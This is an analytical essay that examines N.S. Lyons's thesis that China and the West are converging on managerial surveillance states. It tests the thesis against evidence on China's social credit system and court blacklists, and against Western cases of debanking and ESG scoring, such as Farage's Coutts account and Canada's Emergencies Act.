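# N.S. Lyons's thesis that China and the West are converging on a managerial surveillance state

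## Who is N.S. Lyons, and why does he think China and the West are converging?

"The China Convergence" is a political essay of over 29,000 words that the American writer N.S. Lyons published in August 2023 in The Upheaval, his Substack newsletter. Lyons argues that China and the Western democracies are becoming the same kind of state, although politicians present them as opposites in a new cold war. In both, he says, a class of professional administrators runs government, business and much of private life, and holds its position through surveillance, blacklists and censorship. The essay's admirers are mostly on the American right; one wrote in Tree of Woe's *Managerialism* that it might be the most important Substack post of the year.

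N.S. Lyons is the pen name of Nathan Levine, an analyst of China and geopolitics. He had worked at the Asia Society in New York, according to the sinologist Geremie Barmé in China Heritage's *Ready Player One*, and had written for the magazine Palladium in 2021 about Wang Huning, the Chinese Communist Party's leading ideologist. He later held visiting fellowships at two conservative think tanks, the Heritage Foundation in Washington and the Danube Institute in Hungary. Lyons disclosed his name on 6 June 2025, the day the New York Times printed an opinion essay by him. Eight days later he told readers that he was "going in", meaning into the US State Department, and that his newsletter was going "on ice". He also said a book was coming, for which he has a contract with Basic Books. UnHerd reported that he would take a senior policy role at the State Department, helping to reformulate American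 international strategy, and that he had more than 50,000 subscribers.

### Burnham's managerial revolution

Lyons takes his theory from James Burnham, whom Mahoney, in *Flawed Prophet*, describes as once among America's sharpest Marxist intellectuals. Burnham's book *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) starts from the fact that the owners of large firms no longer run them. Only trained executives and engineers can keep the plant working, and Burnham expected power to pass to them. He foresaw a society, neither capitalist nor socialist, in which private property would survive, the state would dominate the economy, and democracy would not last. He thought Nazi Germany, Stalin's Russia and Roosevelt's America were all moving toward it, so the theory included the idea that hostile systems are secretly alike from the start.

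Burnham had fallen into obscurity by his death in 1987. *Marxing America Great Again* (Ford, 2026) traces the revival of his ideas through Samuel Francis, an adviser to the politician Patrick Buchanan. Francis, who also advocated white supremacy, recast the theory as a struggle between a managerial elite and "Middle America". Writers close to Donald Trump's movement then took up his version. Lyons brings China into the argument, and he knows the country better than most of these writers do.

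### Why managers multiply

His argument begins with industrialisation, when armies, ministries, factories and schools grew too large to run without specialist managers. These managers gain whenever an organisation becomes bigger and more complicated, because complexity creates work that only they can do. So they push for growth, which requires more managers, who then push for more growth. In his October 2024 reply to the scholar Nathan Pinkoski, published in The Upheaval, Lyons calls this the "managerial doom loop" and says it works the same way in a company, a country or a civilisation. Once managers have filled an organisation, they look for things to manage outside it. Tasks that families, churches and neighbours used to perform become "problems" that experts take over.

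The incentive is plausible, but Lyons's account includes nothing that would limit it. A firm with too many managers has higher costs than a leaner rival, and a government with too many has to fund them through taxes. Lyons does not estimate how strong the loop is against these pressures. His most specific figures come from a speech to the Civitas Canada conference in Ottawa, published in The Upheaval as *Managerial Bureaucracy's Threat to Democracy and Humanity* (2025). He said that one in four Canadians works for the government and that the public sector makes up 40 to 60% of the economy, depending on the method of calculation. He attributes this to the doom loop and dismisses economic demand as the cause. But Canadian governments also pay for most schooling and health care, and an ageing population needs more health care, so both explanations predict a large public sector.

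### The seven beliefs

Self-interest alone would make a poor public case for expansion, so Lyons argues that the class developed an ideology that makes it sound like a moral duty. "Managerialism" is his word both for the rule of the managers and for this way of thinking, at whose heart is the conviction that people and societies can be understood and controlled like machines. Daniel Witt, in Salvo's *A Tyranny of Managers*, lists the seven beliefs that the essay ascribes to managers:

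1. Technocratic scientism: science can and should engineer all human affairs.
2. Utopianism: the right management can produce a perfect society.
3. Meliorism: no evil is a permanent part of the human condition, only a problem awaiting a solution.
4. Liberationism: old customs and ideas are a prison, and humanity must get out of it.
5. Hedonistic materialism: meeting people's material and psychological needs is enough to fulfil them completely.
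6. Homogenising cosmopolitan universalism: human beings are interchangeable, and one ideal system of management suits them all.
7. Abstraction and dematerialisation: a virtual or theoretical reality, which is easier to manipulate, should replace attachment to actual places and things.

China differs on hedonism and cosmopolitanism, Lyons concedes. In their place its rulers teach collectivism and individual sacrifice for the good of the whole.

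This is a bigger concession than he suggests. He says managers hold their beliefs because those beliefs serve their interests. But if pleasure serves those interests in America and self-denial serves them in China, interests alone can't explain why each country has the creed it does.

Charles Haywood, a right-wing reviewer who admires the essay, challenges this point in The Worthy House's *On N. S. Lyons's “The China Convergence”* (2023). He argues that China is no longer a left-wing regime, because its government has cracked down on video games, pornography and what it sees as the feminisation of men, and has nothing equivalent to "wokeism", the identity politics that Lyons treats as a tool of the American managers. Haywood concludes that the two ruling ideologies have diverged. He also thinks Lyons underplays the left's role by calling the American regime an "extreme center", since he believes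 it is pursuing the same programme the left has pursued since 1789.

Lyons could reply that if one structure can carry opposite creeds, the structure may be what matters, and that Burnham said as much. But this reply would weaken his case. A state that promotes traditional manliness isn't trying to liberate anyone from old customs, so liberationism, the fourth belief, looks doubtful for China as well. That leaves a shared faith in science, planning and problem-solving, which is much less sinister than the full list. Haywood's own alternative, a single left-wing project running from the French Revolution to the human resources department, is at least as sweeping as the theory he is correcting.

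### Failure, force and the party-state

Lyons argues that management fails because human cleverness cannot control everything. "Building the Tower of Babel never works," he writes in a passage that Salvo quotes. Such failures are unusually dangerous for a managerial regime because, as Haywood reports the argument, its only claim to rule is technical ability, unlike a king, who remains king even if he governs badly. The regime's experts cannot conclude that they should manage less, so they add controls, which make the system more complex and lead to further failures.

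From then on the regime's main task is what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance", the prevention of unrest and dissent. Lyons applies the phrase to Western governments too, and says they turned to it with Trump's rise in 2016, when they began to fear a revolt of the public. Their main method, he says, is to treat political disputes as security threats. Emergency powers then become permanent, and officials use the law as an instrument, adjusting it to the needs of the moment.

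Lyons thinks this leads to a party-state, in which a ruling party and the state have fused and no institution can stay neutral. In an extract from the essay that UnHerd published that August, Lyons (2023) argued that China is openly a party-state and the West is becoming one without a formal party. A bank or an employer must side with the ruling class or count as its enemy. Western institutions take its side without being ordered to, he argues, because managers everywhere share the same interests and want the approval of the same peers. He compares a human resources department to a Communist Party cell because it can watch colleagues, report on them and spread the approved opinions.

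The comparison shows how conformity can spread without orders, but it leaves out the chain of command behind a party cell in a Chinese company, which belongs to a hierarchy that ends in the Politburo and is backed by the police. A human resources department answers only to an employer, and an employee who falls out with it can work elsewhere. Lyons's argument about the West therefore depends on showing that other employers would also refuse to hire that person.

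Lyons allows for a difference in means. China is a "hard" managerial regime, in which the state acts openly and relies on force. Western countries are "soft" ones, where nominally private bodies do most of the managing, through persuasion and control of information. The distinction makes the theory more believable, but it raises a question about the word "convergence". In the extract, Lyons describes China as "just a bit further down the path", with the West following. That doesn't necessarily mean the gap between them is closing. For the systems to converge, the West must be hardening faster than China is, or China must be growing softer. Lyons hints at the latter when he describes the "Fengqiao experience", the Chinese leadership's old dream of a people who police one another so that the state doesn't have to, but nearly all his evidence of movement concerns the West.

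### Wilson and Dewey

Lyons also traces the two systems to common ancestors. One is Woodrow Wilson, who argued in the 1880s that administration should be separate from politics and run by trained officials. Lyons often quotes Wilson's phrase "a clumsy nuisance, a rustic handling delicate machinery", and in the Ottawa speech he presents it as a description of the public. The meaning is a little different in Wilson's *The Study of Administration* (1887), where the nuisance is public criticism of the daily details of government. In the next sentence, Wilson calls the same criticism "altogether indispensable" when it oversees general policy. The quotation does reflect his wish to shield officials from interference, but he still wanted the public to have a role in government.

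The other ancestor is the philosopher John Dewey, who wanted American schools to teach scientific habits of mind and help rebuild society. In 1919 he began a long lecture tour of China, just as a movement against tradition was growing there. Admirers called him a second Confucius. Chen Duxiu, who would co-found the Chinese Communist Party in 1921, thought Dewey embodied the movement's spirit.

That shows that Dewey was popular with a future Communist. It does not establish that Chinese communism owes him its managerial character, since Chinese readers could find in his work both an ally of Marxism and its exact opposite. In a 1956 judgement listed with Su (1995), *A critical evaluation of John Dewey's influence on Chinese education*, the historians Franz Michael and George Taylor summed up his message as democracy through a slow process, whereas Mao's party chose revolution. Also, if large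 organisations produce managerial rule by themselves, China would have developed it whether or not Dewey had visited, so the intellectual lineage does not support the theory.

### Shared mechanism or imitation?

Lyons gives two explanations for the convergence and does not separate them. One is that China and the West face the same pressures and have the same kind of elite, so they are becoming alike independently. The other is that the West is copying China. Lyons writes that closing a dissenter's bank account "appears to be a lesson taken directly from the Chinese method", and that Western elites "seem to have concluded" that they can start on their own version of China's social credit system, a scheme of records and blacklists.

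The two causes call for different evidence. A shared mechanism should show up in every industrial society, including those with no interest in China, and it would be hard to stop. Copying should leave traces, such as officials who studied the Chinese practice or Western measures that appear soon after Chinese ones, and a legislature could decide against it. The extract's only evidence of copying is resemblance, and Lyons himself hedges with "appears" and "seem".

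Lyons's later writing weakens the copying claim further. In his paper, Pinkoski traced the political use of banks to Washington. After the attacks of September 2001, American security officials learned to isolate targets by making banks afraid for their reputations, and George W. Bush's staff predicted that "the banks will fall into line". In his reply in The Upheaval, Lyons had "no significant disagreement" with this history. By the Ottawa speech he was saying that Justin Trudeau's Canadian government had been the first to use debanking against protest, and that Brazil learned it by watching Canada. Neither account requires the West to have learned debanking from China. That leaves the shared mechanism as the explanation, which Lyons seems to prefer anyway. He warned Pinkoski that looking for the source in the decisions of bankers and security officials risked getting cause and effect backwards.

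### Orwell's objection

To show that all this was foreseen, Lyons quotes George Orwell, who "prophesied in 1945" that capitalism was disappearing without socialism replacing it, and that a planned, centralised, undemocratic society was arising instead. Orwell wrote those words as a summary of Burnham's thesis in "Second Thoughts on James Burnham", a 1946 essay attacking him. Chronicles, a magazine sympathetic to Burnham, also introduces them as a summary.

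Haywood noticed that Lyons leaves out Orwell's attack on Burnham. Orwell accepted much of Burnham's description of the present but objected to his forecasts. He complained that Burnham was always "predicting the continuation of the thing that is happening". He attributed this habit to the worship of power, which makes whoever is winning look invincible. For example, in 1941, when German armies controlled Europe, Burnham predicted that Germany would win the war.

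The charge fits Lyons only in part. He doesn't worship the managers, and he argues that their system eventually breaks down, so his theory is more than an extrapolation from recent events. But when he discusses the future in the extract, he reasons just as Orwell described. He sees no reason why, "on the current trajectory", the methods used by banks should not spread to every other sector, and he expects managerial control only to tighten. Eighteen months later he had changed his mind about the trajectory. In "American Strong Gods", a February 2025 essay that China Heritage reprints, he greeted Trump's assault on the "permanent managerial state in Washington" as the end of an era.

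### How the thesis changed, and what could count against it

Between 2023 and 2025 China became less central to Lyons's argument. In his reply to Pinkoski, he names liberalism, communism and fascism as three rival forms of managerialism and concentrates on the liberal one, which he thinks won the Cold War and then set out to manage the planet. By the Ottawa speech he had reduced the seven beliefs to six, no longer listing meliorism separately. He kept hedonism and cosmopolitanism but now attributed them to the managerial class in general, with no exception for China. He had also made his remedy personal as well as political, arguing that people must recover the courage to govern themselves. In the New York Times a month later, in a passage Ford quotes, Levine described populism as part of an "anti-managerial revolution", and he then joined the administration that he credited with leading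 it. Barmé, a fierce critic of that administration, sees a different kind of convergence. He argues that Xi Jinping's autocracy and the American new right both favour elite rule, hidden manipulation and populist propaganda.

The newer version fits China less well than the old one did. Lyons said in Ottawa that power in a managerial regime is spread through faceless bureaucracies, rather than held by the people or "some dictatorial executive". But China has Xi, who removed the limit on his own terms as president in 2018 and has purged many officials. Lyons also said that the managerial worldview cannot tolerate sovereign nations, yet the Chinese government defends its sovereignty more loudly than almost anything else.

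It is hard to say whether such mismatches, or anything else, would count against the theory. Lyons uses "managerialism" to cover Hitler, Stalin, the European Union and diversity training. He told Pinkoski that American surveillance of the world's bank accounts was "essentially inevitable", and that the enlargement of NATO was too. The theory explains a bureaucracy's growth as the doom loop, and it also predicts the bureaucracy's failure. If voters rebel, they are reacting to the bureaucracy, and if officials resist the voters, they are protecting their class. Ford likens such theories of elite capture to Marxism. The comparison fits Lyons's theory closely, since both explain people's beliefs by their class and can explain away their objections the same way.

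Even so, Lyons's subject is real. An essay in Compact argues, without relying on China, that technocratic managerialism is a real ideology that is disguised as merely applying the rules and has outlasted a decade of populism. A testable version of Lyons's thesis would be the narrower claim that penalties for dissent in Western countries are rising towards the Chinese level, that banks, platforms and employers are losing the power to refuse what the state wants, and that courts and elections are getting worse at reversing such measures.

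## Does China's social credit system work as Lyons describes?

Lyons begins his account of China in Fengqiao, a township in Zhejiang province. In the 1960s its residents dealt with "reactionary elements" themselves, so the authorities did not have to round anyone up, and Mao told the Communist Party to learn from them. Lyons thinks Xi Jinping has revived this "Fengqiao experience" by adding the internet and digital surveillance, and he calls the social credit system the "jewel in the crown" of the effort.

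As Lyons describes it, the system is meant to give every person, company and organisation a single aggregated score that changes with their behaviour. A high score brings priority for travel, loans, housing, university places and health care. People with low scores can lose access to banks, the right to buy property and their children's places at certain schools. Anyone who knows too many people with low scores risks getting a low score too, so people avoid the "discredited".

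### Who gets a score

China has no national score for individuals, and it had none when Lyons wrote. According to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, the system is a loose collection of blacklists, databases and local schemes, most of which don't use scores. It grew out of attempts some 25 years ago to deal with counterfeit goods and unpaid debts. Lyons writes only that the system "intends" to score everyone, but the government never planned a single score or meant to integrate the system fully. When researchers asked local officials in 2019 what social credit was, the officials asked them the same question. In April 2025, Table.Media's *Social Credit System* still reported no comprehensive score.

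Lyons is closer to the truth about companies, which are the system's main target. Under a national standard in force since June 2025, a company can receive an aggregated rating based on its penalties, blacklist entries and tax and environmental grades (Zumholz 2025, *Comprehensive Score*). The rating differs by region. Ecovis' *No Trace Left* reports that 25.51 million businesses were affected when the market regulator stopped displaying old entries for "abnormal operations". About 20 million of them were individual businesses, so company regulation reaches many ordinary people too.

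A few cities did score their residents. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied an officially praised scheme in a city of one million people that they call "Meritown". They analysed its 2019 rulebook and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. According to SCCEI's *Assessing China's “National Model” Social Credit System*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, every adult started with 1,000 points. The rulebook had 124 rules for rewards and 265 for penalties. Residents gained 50 points for 300 hours of volunteering and lost 50 for abusing a family member. Neighbourhood committee staff reported everyday behaviour, such as how people disposed of their rubbish. Top scorers got discounts on heating, while the police monitored people in the lowest class.

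Two-thirds of the penalised acts were already offences under existing law or regulations. The rest included some of the best evidence for Lyons's view. Political acts made up a quarter of the 71 most severe offences. Two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal, so officials were using the score to punish people for complaining about them.

But only 19 of China's roughly 330 cities had such schemes, and the central government had turned against them before Lyons published his essay. In 2019 the state planning agency ordered cities to use points only for rewards. A wider crackdown began at the end of 2020, after some local governments used social credit to enforce mask-wearing. Rongcheng, the county-level city in Shandong best known for scoring its residents, made its scheme voluntary and shortened the list of behaviours it covered. The China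 Story reports that German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about the points any more.

The claim about low-scoring friends probably comes from Sesame Credit, a commercial score that the Alibaba subsidiary Ant Financial launched in 2015. The score was based largely on shopping habits, and the scores of a user's friends made up 5%. The central bank refused Sesame Credit an official licence in 2017, and it remains voluntary. So Lyons treats a commercial score, a handful of city experiments and a set of government blacklists as a single system.

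### What happens to someone who ignores a debt

The blacklists are real, and the largest one for individuals is the Supreme People's Court's list of "judgment defaulters", people who haven't obeyed a court ruling. Suppose a shop owner owes a supplier 200,000 yuan, loses the lawsuit and still doesn't pay. When the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment, the court looks for the shop owner's assets. He goes on the list if he has money and refuses to pay, but the court shouldn't list him if he has none. In its March 2026 report to the national legislature, the Supreme People's Court (2026) said that courts leave people who can't pay off the list and can give a grace period to debtors who are willing and able to recover.

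The court then publishes his name and part of his identity number online. He can no longer buy plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods, according to Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*. The court can also impose the spending limits in a separate order, so a debtor who is too poor to be put on the list may still face them. In Dai's *Life as one of China's 13 million ‘deadbeats’ means slow trains*, a businessman spends more than 30 hours on a train for a journey that takes about three by air. Listed debtors also can't send their children to expensive schools, Business Insider reported in 2017. They may also lose access to mobile payments, which are widely used in China, according to PYMNTS's *Chinese Borrowers Barred From Mobile Payments Amid Record Defaults*.

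Public shaming also continues. In August 2026, courts in Jiangxi province published the details of 132 defaulters and invited readers to look for anyone they knew (Ifeng, *132 People Exposed at Once*, 2026).

The court takes the shop owner off the list if he pays, but he may go to trial if he tries to get round the restrictions. Cao describes a debtor named Gu who took 25 trips abroad and used his parents-in-law's bank cards to make more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. A court convicted him. In 2025, Chinese courts convicted 4,461 people of refusing to comply with rulings.

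A single court ruling puts the shop owner at risk of being blacklisted, paying the supplier gets him off the list, and his friends' records don't change. On Lyons's account, his score would have started falling before any judge was involved, perhaps because of what he bought or whom he knew. His friends' scores would have fallen too, and paying the supplier would have been only one of many things he had to put right. Lyons is right about the shame, the travel bans and some of the trouble with schools, but wrong about what causes them. The punishments can still be grossly disproportionate. Courts have blacklisted companies over unpaid fines of 500 yuan, about $70, and banned their executives from flying or leaving the country.

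The list held over 8.5 million people in December 2023, up from 5.7 million in early 2020, according to a Financial Times count cited by PYMNTS. It shrank in 2024 for the first time in a decade, according to China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025). Courts added 2.457 million entries that year and removed 2.821 million (Zhitong Caijing, 2025). The Supreme People's Court reported a further fall of 5.2% in 2025. If these figures were all counted the same way, about 7.7 million people remained on the list at the end of 2025, a little over half of one per cent of the population. Dai's figure of 13 million for 2019 doesn't fit this series, and may include people who had already left the list.

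### The rules since 2025

The China Story's suggestion that the social credit system might be dying now looks wrong. Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to improve social credit system* (2025) reported that the party and the government issued a guideline in March 2025 with 23 measures for a system covering "all types of entities" under unified rules. In spring 2026 the state planner issued lists setting out 13 categories of public credit information and 14 punishments, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026). There is still no national law governing the system. The planner published a draft in November 2022, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed it as "not yet enacted" in January 2026.

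Most of the new rules give people on blacklists more protection. Since April 2026, with some exceptions, people who have corrected a violation have had the right to apply for "credit repair". Under the *Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair*, the authorities must then stop publishing and sharing the record and lift the penalties. The financial regulator's blacklist, in force since October 2026, covers offences such as loan fraud. According to Ni (2026), in *Rules Issued for the List of Seriously Untrustworthy Entities*, the regulator must warn people and let them respond before listing them, and those listed can apply for early removal after a year.

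Other changes look closer to what Lyons describes. People's Daily Online's *National “Trustworthy List” Makes the Value of Honesty Visible* (2026) reported that a national list of rewards for the "trustworthy" came out in November 2026. Economic Daily's *No Shortcut to Credit Repair* (2026) stresses that credit repair changes only the status of a record and never deletes the history. Some cities are also still writing rules for individuals. Chaoyang's *Social Credit Regulation* (2026) defines "social credit" as keeping one's legal and contractual obligations, which is far narrower than Lyons's "observed behaviour", but it places the work under the leadership of the party committee. The courts are not an independent check, since they also pledge to uphold the party's "absolute leadership".

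### Fengqiao and the jaywalkers

Officials now use "Fengqiao experience" mainly to mean settling disputes locally before they reach a judge. The Supreme People's Court reported that early mediation settled 4.36 million disputes in the first three quarters of 2026, and that courts had connected with 34,000 township governance centres by September. In a Chongqing case from the court's March report, 959 home buyers settled with a developer, which prevented more than 2,000 further disputes.

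This is very different from villagers denouncing class enemies, but Lyons has a point about the purpose. Angry home buyers may protest as well as sue, so a mediator who settles their dispute early serves both them and the authorities. Papagianneas (2023), in *Smart Governance in China's Political-Legal System*, describes "social governance" as an approach to public security and stability maintenance. He also notes that the police increasingly use big data to prevent crimes as well as solve them.

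Lyons's most vivid evidence is his own memory. He writes that everyone jaywalked when he visited China in the 2000s and as late as the mid-2010s, but that nobody in the cities does now, because cameras recognise offenders, a billboard shows their faces and names, and a fine goes to their bank. Police in several cities, including Shenzhen, did install such systems, though these don't need a social credit score to work. They could also be crude. In 2018, the one in Ningbo publicly identified the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu as a jaywalker after a camera picked up her face from an advertisement on a bus. Lyons offers no figures for jaywalking before and after the cameras arrived, and ordinary fines, railings and traffic wardens could also have changed how people cross the road.

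The rules on such cameras tightened in June 2025. Organisations can now install facial recognition in public places only where public security requires it, and they must put up a sign. Businesses can't make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. These rules restrain shops and landlords more than the police, who can usually claim a public security reason.

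### What Chinese citizens think, and what firms do

Lyons believes that only a few years of "conditioning by the machine" have overwritten centuries of Chinese attitudes. Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo have better evidence than a visitor's impressions. For their book *Governing Digital China*, they began fieldwork in 2015 and ran a nationally representative, face-to-face survey on political trust, online discussion and social credit. Stockmann said in an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*) that the average internet user prefers less censorship and that a "very, very significant percentage" take steps to protect their privacy.

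The privacy finding is fairly persuasive because respondents reported what they did on their phones as well as what they thought. Those who feared the authorities would have had reason to hide such views, so the true share may be higher. But the data predate the pandemic, and Stockmann says researchers could not run such a survey in China today.

Papagianneas cites a survey by Chen and Li (2020) in which the vast majority of online respondents thought algorithms would benefit the law and legal institutions. This doesn't contradict Stockmann and Luo, because people can welcome algorithms in the courts and still dislike being watched.

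Stockmann and Luo call the Chinese arrangement "popular corporatism". The state is in charge, but it depends on companies such as Tencent and Alibaba for data and expertise, and those companies have to keep their users. When a platform becomes too controlling, some users move to a less censored one, and the companies sometimes adjust in response. Users' influence is limited, however, because about 99% of Chinese internet users are on WeChat, and Sesame Credit is part of Alipay, which has only one major competitor. Still, Lyons's account of a "machine" leaves out this bargaining, and his theory that nominally private firms serve a ruling class would have to account for it.

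### How much the errors matter

If Lyons only wanted to show that China is a hard managerial regime, he would hardly need the social credit score. The March report by the Supreme People's Court includes the publisher Li Yanhe's conviction for inciting separatism, which a criminal court reached without using a score. Yang (2024), in *China*, cites Freedom House ratings that place China in the bottom tenth of countries for political rights and freedoms.

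The evidence also supports Lyons's account of the beliefs behind the system. Papagianneas reviewed 120 Chinese articles on "smart governance" from 2014 to 2021 and found that they expressed a belief that data and automation can make government scientific. He traces this belief to Marxism-Leninism and its view of people as malleable, which is close to Lyons's idea of society as a machine. Knight (2025), in *Trust is good, control is better*, adds a more concrete link to the West than Lyons's story about John Dewey. Norbert Wiener, the American who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), went to teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1935. That year the engineer Qian Xuesen left China for MIT, and he later brought American ideas about managing complex systems back to China.

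The errors weaken the claim of convergence more. Lyons's comparison of social credit with Western ratings such as ESG scores depends on China having one score that follows a person through life. China has no such score, and the closest counterparts are a debt-collection blacklist and a compliance rating for companies, which are much less alarming models. China's policing and censorship are still alarming, but they rely on a ruling party that controls the courts, and that control is where China and the West differ most.

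Yang's account supports Lyons's thesis better than the social credit score does. Yang describes how China moved, from the late 1970s on, away from rule by open fear and toward economic incentives, information and subtler control. Lyons only hints at this softening. But Yang warns that slower growth and better surveillance technology could push China back toward coercion.

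## Are Western debanking and censorship an early form of the Chinese system?

A Chinese debtor loses the right to buy plane tickets after a court has ruled against him. In most of the Western cases that Lyons compares with China, a private company acts alone, without a court ruling and often without giving a reason. Lyons still sees these cases as a "nascent" version of the Chinese system.

Lyons starts from the fact that most payments now go through a bank or a payment company. Someone who loses an account will struggle to receive wages, rent a home or buy anything online, and Lyons says all other banks will "inevitably" refuse the same customer. Companies turn away controversial customers without instructions because such customers bring "reputational risk". Lyons takes that phrase to mean the danger of seeming to oppose the ruling class.

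"Inevitably" is too strong. Britain's largest banks must offer a basic account to legal residents unless financial crime rules prevent it, and Canadian banks have a similar duty. The United States has no such rule, and about 5.6 million American households had no bank account in 2023, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. These households use cash and prepaid cards, which is expensive and inconvenient, but they still get paid and rent homes.

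Still, a bad record can follow a customer from bank to bank. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2025) says banks routinely rely on compliance databases and adverse press reports. In 2014 HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London. The mosque later discovered that World-Check, a database many banks use, had listed it under terrorism. In 2017 the database's owner apologised and paid £10,000 in damages. The mosque's case is closer to Lyons's mechanism than most of his own examples, although the banks feared terrorism laws rather than the mosque's opinions.

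### Farage and Coutts

Lyons's main British case is Nigel Farage, the Brexit campaigner who now leads the Reform party. In June 2023 he revealed that Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest, was closing his accounts. Farage obtained the bank's internal papers, and Ormerod (2023) quotes minutes in which its "wealth reputational risk committee" doubted that keeping him was "compatible with Coutts". The papers mentioned his friendship with Donald Trump and his opposition to net zero, so Lyons is right that politics played a part.

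Farage's public statements may not have been the main reason Coutts closed his account. NatWest hired the law firm Travers Smith, which concluded in October 2023 that the closure was lawful and mainly commercial, because Coutts was losing money on him. The firm found that his statements had supported the decision but not determined it. Farage called the report a whitewash, and a review the bank paid for deserves some suspicion. But the commercial and political explanations could both be true, because a bank might well drop an unprofitable customer it disliked when it would have kept one it liked.

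The aftermath fits Lyons's theory badly. Ministers took Farage's side, whereas the theory implies that the British state, which owned almost 40% of NatWest, should have rewarded the bank for dropping an enemy of the regime. NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, resigned under government pressure after admitting that she had discussed Farage's account with a BBC journalist, and the head of Coutts then resigned too. Coutts had offered to let Farage keep his accounts before Lyons's extract appeared. In March 2025, NatWest apologised to Farage and settled with him for an undisclosed sum.

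### Why banks close accounts

British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 in 2016–17, according to figures the Financial Conduct Authority released under freedom of information law. Political bias can't explain most of the increase, since few of those customers can have been known for their opinions.

Money-laundering rules explain debanking better. A bank can face an enormous fine for handling criminal money but loses almost nothing by turning away a small customer, so it drops anyone who looks risky or would cost too much to check. Kingsley Napley (2023) says the regulator recognised this problem as early as 2016, and notes that ethnic minority customers and a gender-critical parents' group have lost accounts. The lawyer Robert Amsterdam blames the state's "extreme pressures" on banks over politically exposed persons, meaning politicians and others whom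 the rules treat as a corruption risk (*There are still lessons to be learned from the Coutts vs Farage*, 2023).

The evidence for political closures is weaker. In September 2023 the regulator reported that, in the year to June, no firm had told it of closing an account mainly because of a customer's political views. That year included Coutts's decision on Farage, so the finding depends heavily on the word "mainly" and on what banks choose to report. Parliament's Treasury Committee found that eight large banks had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in 2023, and that the banks attributed about 4,200 of these closures to "risk appetite". Some of those 4,200 could have been politically motivated, but even if all of them were, they would make up only about 3% of the total.

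The compliance explanation supports part of Lyons's theory. The economist Robert Skidelsky blames "regulatory zeal" for what he calls unchecked financial blacklisting, and he thinks many people could soon face something akin to China's social credit system (Skidelsky (2024), in *The Great Unbanking*). The growth in rules and in the staff who apply them looks a lot like Lyons's doom loop. But the compliance explanation doesn't support his claim that silencing people is "the point" of debanking, because a shopkeeper who loses his account for handling a lot of cash isn't being silenced.

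Parliament has since changed the rules. For contracts made since April 2026, British banks must generally give customers 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account. Banks can still close accounts to protect their own reputation, as the law firm Kingsley Napley pointed out when the Treasury announced the change.

### The Canadian truckers

The Canadian case is more serious. In January and February 2022, protesters against Covid restrictions filled central Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks, and others blocked border crossings. On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since it became law in 1988. An order that took effect the next day required financial firms to stop serving anyone engaged "directly or indirectly" in the banned protests, a finance official told Parliament. Firms froze about 280 financial products,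 including credit cards and lines of credit. In other testimony recorded by openparliament.ca (2022), the figure was about 260 frozen accounts, holding C$7.8 million.

The government revoked the order on 23 February. Some members of parliament said that banks had frozen the accounts of people who had only donated or bought merchandise. The police replied, in a statement read out in parliament, that they had given banks the names of protest "influencers" and of vehicle owners and drivers, but never a list of donors (openparliament.ca).

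This looks more like Chinese practice than anything else on Lyons's list, but the banks acted because the government told them to, not as part of a system that needs no orders. The Federal Court of Appeal found that the order had "effectively deputized" the banks as agents of the police, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

The courts also found the operation unlawful. The first ruling, in January 2024, held that there had been no national emergency and that the government had violated the rights of people with frozen accounts (JURIST (2024)). The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously agreed in January 2026, finding that the government had exceeded its legal powers and that its order had made banks disclose customers' property without a warrant (*2026 FCA 6* (2026)). But the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October to hear the government's appeal, and a public inquiry had found in 2023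 that the government met the legal standard (Bronskill (2026), in *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies*).

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, one of the winning parties, is an established legal charity of the kind Lyons would expect to side with the regime. Its director accepts that such powers are "necessary in extreme circumstances", but the association still took the government to court to defend protesters' rights (CCLA's *Emergencies Act Case* (2026)).

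### Payment companies and ESG scores

Private companies did act first in Canada. GoFundMe, a fundraising site, shut down the truckers' campaign ten days before the government declared an emergency, after hearing from the police. It first planned to pass unclaimed donations to charities, then refunded all the donors after an outcry, so Lyons's claim that it "seized" the money is inaccurate.

PayPal retreated too. In September 2022 it closed the account of the Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, and restored it about two weeks later. It also withdrew a clause that would have let it take $2,500 from users for spreading "misinformation", and said it had published the text by mistake. Lyons's other American example is Joseph Mercola, a critic of vaccines whose accounts JPMorgan Chase closed in 2023. The US drug regulator had warned his business in 2021 about selling unapproved products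 as Covid treatments, so the bank may have dropped him for compliance reasons. But that wouldn't explain why, as Lyons reports, it also closed the accounts of his employees' wives and children.

Lyons's comparison with social credit rests mostly on ESG scores, which rating firms use to grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Investors may avoid companies with low grades. But the scores apply to companies, not people, and they vary between raters. The economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six raters and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their scores, far lower than it would be if the raters all followed one official standard.

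Companies can also leave Western schemes. Ford, Harley-Davidson and Lowe's all left the Corporate Equality Index, the gay rights scorecard that Lyons mentions, in 2024, and a global alliance of banks committed to net zero disbanded in October 2025. A Chinese company cannot opt out of its official compliance rating. The Western schemes put real pressure on businesses for some years, but much of that pressure turned out to depend on the schemes being fashionable.

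### The Twitter Files and the Missouri case

Lyons bases his argument about censorship on the Twitter Files, internal documents that Elon Musk gave to selected journalists after buying Twitter in October 2022. According to The American Conservative's *Lyons on the Managerial Regime*, they are his main evidence in the full essay that a network of state and private bodies decides what Americans may read. The New York Sun's *Twitter and TikTok* also argued that Americans were becoming more like the Chinese.

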